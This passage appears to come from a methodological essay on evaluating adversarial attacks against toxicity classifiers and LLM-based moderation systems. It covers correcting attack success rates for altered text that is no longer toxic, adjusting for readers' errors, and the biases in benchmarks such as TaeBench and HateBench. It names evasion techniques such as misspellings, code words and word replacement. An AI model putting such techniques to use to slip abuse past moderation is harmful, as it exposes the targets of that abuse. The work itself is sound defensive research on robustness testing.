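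How well a language model reads disguised text also depends on the kind of disguise. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) altered sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways and asked language models to recover the original words. GPT-4o mini recovered most misspelled and sound-alike words even when about half the sentence was altered, but it succeeded only 40% of the time when a single code word replaced an ordinary one. This suggests that a model judge would cope with many misspelled English insults but not with coded ones. No people took the same test, but many readers would also miss an unfamiliar code word, and the text might be harmless to them.

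Yang and colleagues studied the extreme case, visual formatting, where moderation systems flagged fewer than 1% of messages that most readers could recognise. If researchers had used the attacked system to judge whether the messages were still toxic, they would have discarded nearly all of them and concluded that the attack produces harmless text.

None of these studies reports how often a model and a human reader agree about the toxicity of the same misspelled text. Until someone measures that, a good score on ordinary text is weak evidence that a model can judge attack output.

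### Screening by people

Using people as the filter avoids the problem of shared mistakes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this for *Adversarial GLUE*, a collection of altered texts that covers film reviews, duplicate questions and logical inference. They write that around 90% of the attack output either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Their breakdown doesn't support this, because automatic filters removed most of the texts before any annotator saw them.

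One filter dropped texts that didn't fool all three of the models under attack, and another dropped texts with more than 15% of their words changed. Failing either filter doesn't show that a text is invalid. For word-level attacks on film-review sentences, the two filters removed 78% of the successful texts, and people rejected about half of the rest.

| Attack on film-review sentences | Share that reached readers | Share of those that readers rejected |
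|---|---|---|
| SememePSO (word replacement) | 26.5% | 65% |
| TextFooler (word replacement) | 25.4% | 63% |
| BERT-Attack (word replacement) | 21.1% | 52% |
| CompAttack (mixed edits) | 26.5% | 50% |
| TextBugger (misspelling) | 12.7% | 22% |

Even these figures overstate how often the edits changed the label. Five workers labelled each text, and a text was kept only if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original. About two-thirds of the rejections were due to disagreement among the workers. They agreed on a different label for only 17.5% of the texts they labelled.

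Some unaltered sentences would fail this test too. Workers who passed the required training round labelled 89.2% of unaltered sentences correctly. If their errors were independent, at least four out of five workers would be right about 91% of the time, so the test would reject roughly 9% of unaltered sentences.

The rule that a text must fool three models probably raised the rejection rate further. When an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, all three models are likely to change their answers, so texts with changed labels pass this filter easily. The rule also keeps the texts that are hardest for models, whereas a toxicity judge tends to remove them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a concern that choosing texts this way may make comparisons between models unfair, because a new model can do well by making different mistakes.

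TextBugger's low rejection rate fits other evidence that readers can usually decipher a misspelling. The rejection rates for word replacement are a poor guide to abusive text, because raters found 88% of Zhu and colleagues' texts toxic before either toxicity judge had run.

### Rating the texts that the filter discards

Collecting five human ratings for each of the 401,782 texts that reached TaeBench's toxicity judges would cost about $216,000 at the price Asthana and colleagues paid. But a sample is enough to measure the judges' bias.

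Researchers could sample 200 texts that the judges kept and 200 that they discarded, mix them, and have readers rate their toxicity without knowing which are which. At the same price, this would cost about $215. Zhu and colleagues rated only texts that had passed each filter, so they have no ratings of discarded texts for this comparison.

The next step is to run the classifier under test on the texts that readers find toxic. Let m₁ be its miss rate on the kept texts, m₂ its miss rate on the discarded ones, and w the share of all toxic texts that the filter kept. The classifier's miss rate on all the toxic texts is

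w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂.

TaeBench's filter kept about 70.5% of the toxic texts (249,000 out of 353,000). If a classifier missed 20% of the kept toxic texts and 50% of the discarded ones, its miss rate across all of them would be about 29%, and testing it on only the kept texts would understate that rate by nine percentage points. If the classifier missed both groups at the same rate, the filter would have discarded valid examples without making the test any easier.

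With only about 150 toxic texts in the discarded sample, m₂ would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is small enough to detect a gap as large as the one in this example. If the researchers also recorded which judge rejected each text, they could use the ratings to tell whether Mistral's veto removed enough harmless text to justify the toxic text it also removed.

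## Correcting an attack success rate for text that is no longer toxic

Once readers have judged a random sample of an attack's successes, correcting the success rate takes one multiplication. The numbers in this example are invented. An attack alters 1,000 toxic comments, all of which the classifier flags, and the classifier then labels 800 of the altered versions benign. The attack's success rate is 80%. Readers find that 81% of the successes are still toxic, so about 648 of the 800 are real classifier errors, and

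corrected success rate = 0.80 × 0.81 = 64.8%.

The classifier was right to pass the other 152.

The correction can change which attack looks strongest. On Wikipedia comments, Asthana and colleagues report success rates of 82% for TextFooler and 79% for DeepWordBug. Readers still found 74% of TextFooler's successes toxic and 84% of DeepWordBug's, and multiplying by these shares gives corrected rates of 61% and 66%. The shares come from small samples, so the reversal could be due to chance. Even so, a three-point lead in the uncorrected rate isn't enough to show which attack gets more abuse past a classifier.

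### Adjusting for readers' mistakes

Readers also misjudge some ordinary text. Suppose the readers in the invented example also saw unaltered controls. They called 92% of the toxic controls toxic and wrongly flagged 3% of the benign ones. If t is the true share of the successes that are still toxic, readers should call toxic 92% of that share and 3% of the rest:

0.92t + 0.03(1 − t) = 0.81

t = (0.81 − 0.03) / (0.92 − 0.03) = 0.876.

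The adjusted preservation rate is about 88%, and the success rate becomes 0.80 × 0.876, or about 70%. As a check, if 701 of the 800 texts are toxic, readers recognise 645 of them and wrongly flag 3 of the other 99, which gives the 648 they reported.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same formula for studies in which a language model grades answers. They credit it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In general,

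t = (r − f) / (s − f),

where r is the share of altered texts that readers call toxic, s is the share of toxic controls they recognise, and f is the share of benign controls they wrongly flag.

Lee and colleagues use people's answers to identify a language model's mistakes, whereas this adjustment uses the controls' original labels to identify readers' mistakes. Those labels can also be wrong. Readers rejected 8% of the toxic controls, perhaps because they read carelessly or because those comments were never very toxic. If the comments weren't very toxic, the classifier is right to pass altered versions of them, but the adjustment counts those passes as errors. A study can report both 64.8% and 70%, and say which explanation its controls support.

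The adjusted rate is also less precise, because s and f are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of altered texts, m₀ the number of benign controls and m₁ the number of toxic ones. With 200 altered texts and 100 controls of each kind, a 95% interval that treats the readers as perfect runs from 75% to 86%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which also includes small-sample corrections, runs from about 80% to 97%. The corresponding success rate is somewhere between 64% and 77%.

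Most of the controls should be toxic, because when most of the successes are still toxic, the estimate depends much more on how often readers miss toxicity than on how often they see it in benign text. In this example, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of controls would give about 170 toxic and 30 benign ones.

### When the error rates don't carry over

The adjustment assumes that readers make mistakes at the same rates on altered text as on the controls. Strange spelling may break this assumption by making readers miss more insults or suspect abuse where there is none. These two errors have very different effects in the invented example. The controls don't need the same mix of toxic and harmless text as the attack's output, so a study can choose the mix.

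| Toxic altered text that readers recognise | Harmless altered text that they flag | Adjusted preservation rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 3% | 88% | 70% |
| 92% | 15% | 86% | 69% |
| 85% | 3% | 95% | 76% |

A paid reader who skims past a disguised insult has made an error only if the target of the abuse would work it out. If the target would miss it too, the text is no longer toxic and there is nothing to correct. Unaltered controls can't reveal errors caused by the disguise. I would therefore use the error rates from unaltered text as the default and also show how the answer changes under other assumptions, as in the table.

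Error rates can differ between kinds of text. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini label hate speech written by six language models. It disagreed with human labels on about 6% of the texts from one model and 29% of those from another. These figures don't measure human readers' errors, but GPT-5 mini's error rate on one model's texts would have been a badly wrong estimate of its error rate on the other's.

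*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the error this causes, which depends on s − f, the denominator of the adjustment, called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the formula divides by J, a weak judge magnifies any error in the other numbers. The invented readers have a J of 0.89, so the magnification is slight. After its extra training, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, one of the two models that filtered TaeBench, would keep 93% of toxic texts and 44% of harmless ones. Its J is about 0.48, which roughly doubles the errors.

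Comparisons between attacks go wrong even more easily. Suppose 90% of a misspelling attack's successes are still toxic, compared with 85% of a word-replacement attack's. Hurried readers recognise only 85% of the toxic misspelled texts but 92% of the toxic word-replacement texts, so they call 77% of the first attack's successes toxic and 79% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the 92% and 3% from the controls gives 83% and 85%, which ranks the attacks in the wrong order. Fiedler found this error in a comparison of two language models on biology exam questions. The correction used the same error rates for both models and ranked the worse one higher with high confidence.

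### Discarding invalid text afterwards

Multiplying by the preservation rate has the same effect as counting attacks that end in harmless text as failures. The result is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because an attack normally stops at the first altered version that gets past the classifier. If that version is harmless, the attack might still have found an insulting one by continuing. A person sending abuse would continue, because they can see that the message no longer insults anyone.

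In the invented example, the attack produced harmless text for 152 of the 1,000 comments. If half of those 152 also have an insulting version that fools the classifier, an attack that rejected harmless versions as it searched would succeed on 724 comments. Its success rate could be anywhere from 64.8% to 80%, depending on how many of the 152 have such a version, assuming the original search found every comment on which the classifier can be fooled.

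Researchers can measure the difference by rerunning the attack under a stricter rule, as *HateBench* (Shen et al., 2025) did. The study attacked 120 hateful texts written by language models and flagged by each of three detectors. TextFooler was the most successful attack, but it often replaced the word that named the targeted group, so the researchers ran it again with those words off limits. Three of the researchers then judged up to 30 altered texts for each attack and detector, and counted a text as valid if it was still hateful and still aimed at the same group.

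| Detector | TextFooler, unrestricted | TextFooler, group names off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 96.6% × 73.3% = 71% | 85.2% × 95.4% = 81% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 97.4% × 92.6% = 90% | 95.5% × 96.2% = 92% |
| TweetHate | 97.5% × 85.7% = 84% | 95.2% × 100% = 95% |

Each cell is the success rate multiplied by the share of checked texts that were still valid. The restriction lowered the success rate against all three detectors but raised the rate of valid successes. Against Perspective, the unrestricted attack has a corrected success rate of 71%, ten percentage points below what the restricted attack achieved.

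The samples are too small to estimate the gap precisely. If the 73.3% means 22 of 30 texts, its 95% interval is 56% to 86%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 54% to 83%. The validity test was also stricter than a test of toxicity, since an insult redirected at another group fails it. This probably makes the unrestricted attack look worse than if readers had judged only toxicity. Still, the gap is in the expected direction for all three detectors.

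The restriction worked because it blocked a known cause of invalid text and left most other edits available. A rule that also rejects many good edits can lead to an underestimate of what an attacker could do. This may explain part of the drop of more than 70 points that Morris and colleagues saw under their strict similarity thresholds.

### Rules that discard readable abuse

Naturalness rules are especially likely to discard good edits, because real abusers often write strangely. Zhu and colleagues asked raters judging naturalness to consider three questions, including whether the author seemed to have replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning. Someone who types "id!ot" to get past a filter has done this, and the result is still an insult. The raters were supposed to give an overall impression, so a single symbol might not have counted against a text, but the question gave them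 a reason to mark down text that was still toxic.

If a naturalness rule discarded 100 of the 648 valid successes in the invented example, the reported success rate would fall from 64.8% to 54.8%, even though the classifier missed the abuse in all 648.

Real abuse contains a lot of unusual language. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examines online communities devoted to otome games, story-based romance games aimed mainly at women. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, nearly 40% of the toxic passages used variations such as slang, abbreviations or sound-alike words. Posts with disguised abuse also drew an average of 27 comments, compared with 8 for openly toxic posts.

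Most of that variation was community slang and memes, which made up 26% of all toxic passages. Only 5% used sound-alike or look-alike characters. A rule against deliberately altered characters would therefore have excluded little of the abuse in these communities, but a rule requiring standard vocabulary could have excluded a lot. The proportions may be quite different on other platforms. *SinoGlyphBench*, the test of look-alike Chinese characters, more suitably requires that readers still have enough visual evidence to recover the intended phrase.

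### Fixed benchmarks

Harmless texts affect the result differently in a fixed benchmark such as TaeBench, where researchers run a new classifier on existing altered texts. When researchers attack a classifier directly, the numerator contains only texts that the classifier labelled benign, so a harmless text can only inflate the success rate. A fixed benchmark also contains texts that the classifier flags, and if one of these is harmless, the benchmark counts a false alarm as a correct detection.

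In another invented example, a benchmark labels 1,000 altered texts toxic. Readers' judgments of a sample suggest that 115 of them are no longer toxic, roughly the share in Zhu and colleagues' unfiltered output. A classifier labels 400 of the texts benign, so its reported miss rate is 40%. The true rate depends on how many of the 115 nontoxic texts are among those 400.

- If all 115 are, the classifier missed 285 of the 885 toxic texts, or 32%.
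- If none are, it missed 400 of the 885, or 45%.

The true miss rate therefore lies between 32% and 45%. With a for the share of texts the classifier passes and e for the share that is no longer toxic, the limits are

(a − e) / (1 − e) and a / (1 − e),

cut off at 0 and 1. The reported rate is exactly right only if the classifier passes harmless and toxic texts equally often, which here means passing 46 of the 115.

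A useful classifier should pass harmless texts more often than toxic ones, so the true rate is probably below 40%. For instance, if it passed 80% of the harmless texts, it would have missed 308 toxic ones, or 35%. But a classifier that reacts to particular words may flag a harmless text because of a word the edit left in place. To narrow the range, readers can judge samples of both the texts the classifier passed and those it flagged.

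The same formula gives limits for the four systems that Zhu and colleagues tested on altered Wikipedia comments. Raters found 94.17% of the filtered collection toxic, so e is about 5.8% if the share is the same for these comments as for the whole collection.

| System | Reported miss rate | Limits on the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.9% | 3.3% to 9.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 21.7% | 16.8% to 23.0% |
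| Detoxify | 36.2% | 32.2% to 38.4% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 75.8% to 82.0% |

The ranges don't overlap, so harmless texts can't have changed the ranking of the four systems. They matter most for the best system, NeMo Guardrails, because nearly two-thirds of its apparent misses could be harmless texts that it was right to pass. The ranges account only for harmless texts left in the collection, not for the bias from toxic texts that the filter removed.

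### Does filtering improve a classifier's training?

Training a classifier on attack output, as Bespalov and colleagues did, also teaches it wrong labels if some of that output is harmless. Zhu and colleagues tested whether filtering helps by training two classifiers, one based on the small language model DistilBERT and the other on Detoxify. They trained each one on ordinary Wikipedia comments plus either TaeBench's filtered texts or an equal number of unfiltered ones. They then tested the classifiers on held-out toxic altered texts from TaeBench and on 1,575 harmless comments that attacks had altered to look toxic.

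| Altered text added to training | DistilBERT: toxic text missed | Detoxify: toxic text missed | DistilBERT: harmless text flagged | Detoxify: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.99% | 54.28% | 56.38% | 1.59% |
| Unfiltered | 16.55% | 22.92% | 76.31% | 23.81% |
| Filtered | 14.58% | 23.25% | 75.05% | 23.02% |
| Filtered, balanced with harmless altered text | 16.29% | 22.92% | 53.02% | 3.97% |

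Adding any altered text to the training data greatly reduced the share of abuse that the classifiers missed. Filtering that text made little further difference. It improved DistilBERT by about two percentage points and worsened Detoxify by a third of a point, although Zhu and colleagues describe filtered text as better for both. They report one result for each setup, so differences this small may be no larger than the variation between two training runs.

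The test favoured the filtered text because the same two toxicity judges had also filtered the test set. Removing duplicates from only the filtered text may also explain some of DistilBERT's gain. A fairer comparison would remove the duplicates from both sets and have people label the test texts.

The toxicity filter's small effect is unsurprising. Most of the unfiltered output was already toxic, so filtering corrected only about one label in eighteen. An attack that removes the toxicity more often might do much more harm to a classifier trained on its output.

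Adding harmless examples to the training data made a larger difference. Training on altered toxic text alone raised Detoxify's false alarm rate on harmless altered text from under 2% to more than 20%, whether or not the toxic text had been filtered. Balancing the toxic text with harmless altered text lowered the rate to 4%, and Detoxify missed no more abuse than before. DistilBERT's false alarm rate also fell, from 75% to 53%, though it missed slightly more abuse.

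### Reading a published rate

Five questions cover most of what can go wrong with a published success rate:

1. Which texts are in the denominator, and did the classifier label all of them correctly before the edit?
2. Does the rate count only toxic text that the classifier passed, or errors in both directions?
3. Did readers judge a random sample of the successful texts, and how many did they judge?
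4. Did those readers judge toxicity, and did they also see unaltered text?
5. Did the researchers reject invalid text during the search or afterwards, and what did their rules discard?

Some studies count only texts whose original version the model judged correctly. *SinoGlyphBench*, for example, reports conditioned accuracy, which is the share of these texts that the model still judges correctly after they are altered. Excluding texts that the model had already misjudged keeps them from inflating the measured effect of the edits.

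Furniturewala and Zubiaga report no human check. Their attack uses the classifier's internal calculations to choose replacement words, and they say its edits don't perceptibly change the meaning. The few printed examples support this, but nobody has tested the rest. In one printed example, "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" becomes "your terms are consistent with those of most imbeciles", which is clumsy but just as insulting.

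A larger problem is that the attack success rate includes comments that were never toxic. On Wikipedia comments, the attack succeeded on 5,026 of 7,400 texts (67.9%) against a classifier based on BERT and on 2,415 (32.6%) against one based on RoBERTa, a similar model. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, so at least 4,443 of the successes against BERT were harmless comments that the classifier flagged as toxic after the attack. The 67.9% therefore measures errors in general and is of very little use for estimating how often abuse gets through.

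Furniturewala and Zubiaga also appear to have measured the near-zero accuracy in their abstract only on texts where the attack had already succeeded. For a later test, they split BERT's altered comments into two halves of 2,513 texts each, which add up to exactly the 5,026 successes. Accuracy on such texts is bound to be close to zero. If every success began with a correct label, RoBERTa would still have labelled about 62% of all 7,400 comments correctly under attack.

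Mixing the two directions also affects the results for their proposed defence. They switch off attention heads, small components of the model that the attack seems to exploit. With two heads off, RoBERTa's accuracy on altered Wikipedia comments rose by 87 percentage points when 10% of those comments were originally toxic, but by only 10 points when 90% were. The gain fell steadily between those two points, which suggests it would be almost zero on toxic comments alone. The defence seems mainly to stop the classifier from flagging harmless text, which is useful but won't catch people who disguise abuse.

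*Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno) has no human check either. The researchers built a test set of 800 comments by putting "not" before the most toxic words, and they treat every resulting comment as non-toxic. Perspective labelled fewer than 1% of them non-toxic. The best versions of the researchers' correction, which lowers the score of negated phrases, raised this to between 82% and 87%.

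The paper's discussion gives a reason to doubt the labels. In one comment, the software negated "scumbags" and "rot" but left many other highly toxic words in place. Perspective would be right to flag a comment like that, and a correction that passes it would let abuse through. If, hypothetically, 30% of the comments were still toxic, a system that passes 87% of all the comments would have to be passing more than half of the toxic ones. Perspective does wrongly flag negated insults such as "you are not an idiot", but human readers need to confirm the improvement.

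Becker and colleagues repeated the *HateBench* attacks and reviewed a small number of the altered texts by hand. In the one case they describe in detail, a language model had paraphrased texts to get them past Perspective, and 4 of the 10 reviewed texts were no longer hateful. With 10 texts, the 95% interval for the share that stayed hateful runs from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to correct a success rate reliably.

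The replication by Becker and colleagues is more informative about the denominator. Shen and colleagues had used a lower threshold to choose their hateful texts than to decide whether OpenAI's moderation service had missed the altered versions, so 6 of the 120 texts counted as non-hateful before they were altered. When Becker and colleagues drew a new random sample with matching thresholds, success rates against OpenAI's service and TweetHate were about six percentage points lower on average. They note that borderline texts making up 5% of the sample could explain a drop of that size, although chance differences between two samples of 120 may also have contributed.

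Becker and colleagues also attacked a new set of texts whose original labels came from GPT-5 mini. In a check against human labels, about 21% of the texts that GPT-5 mini labeled hateful were not. They attacked a text only if three detectors classified it as hateful, which probably removed many of the mislabeled texts, but nobody reports how many remained. When a reader rates an altered text as harmless, the original may have been harmless too, so a correction would need human ratings of both.
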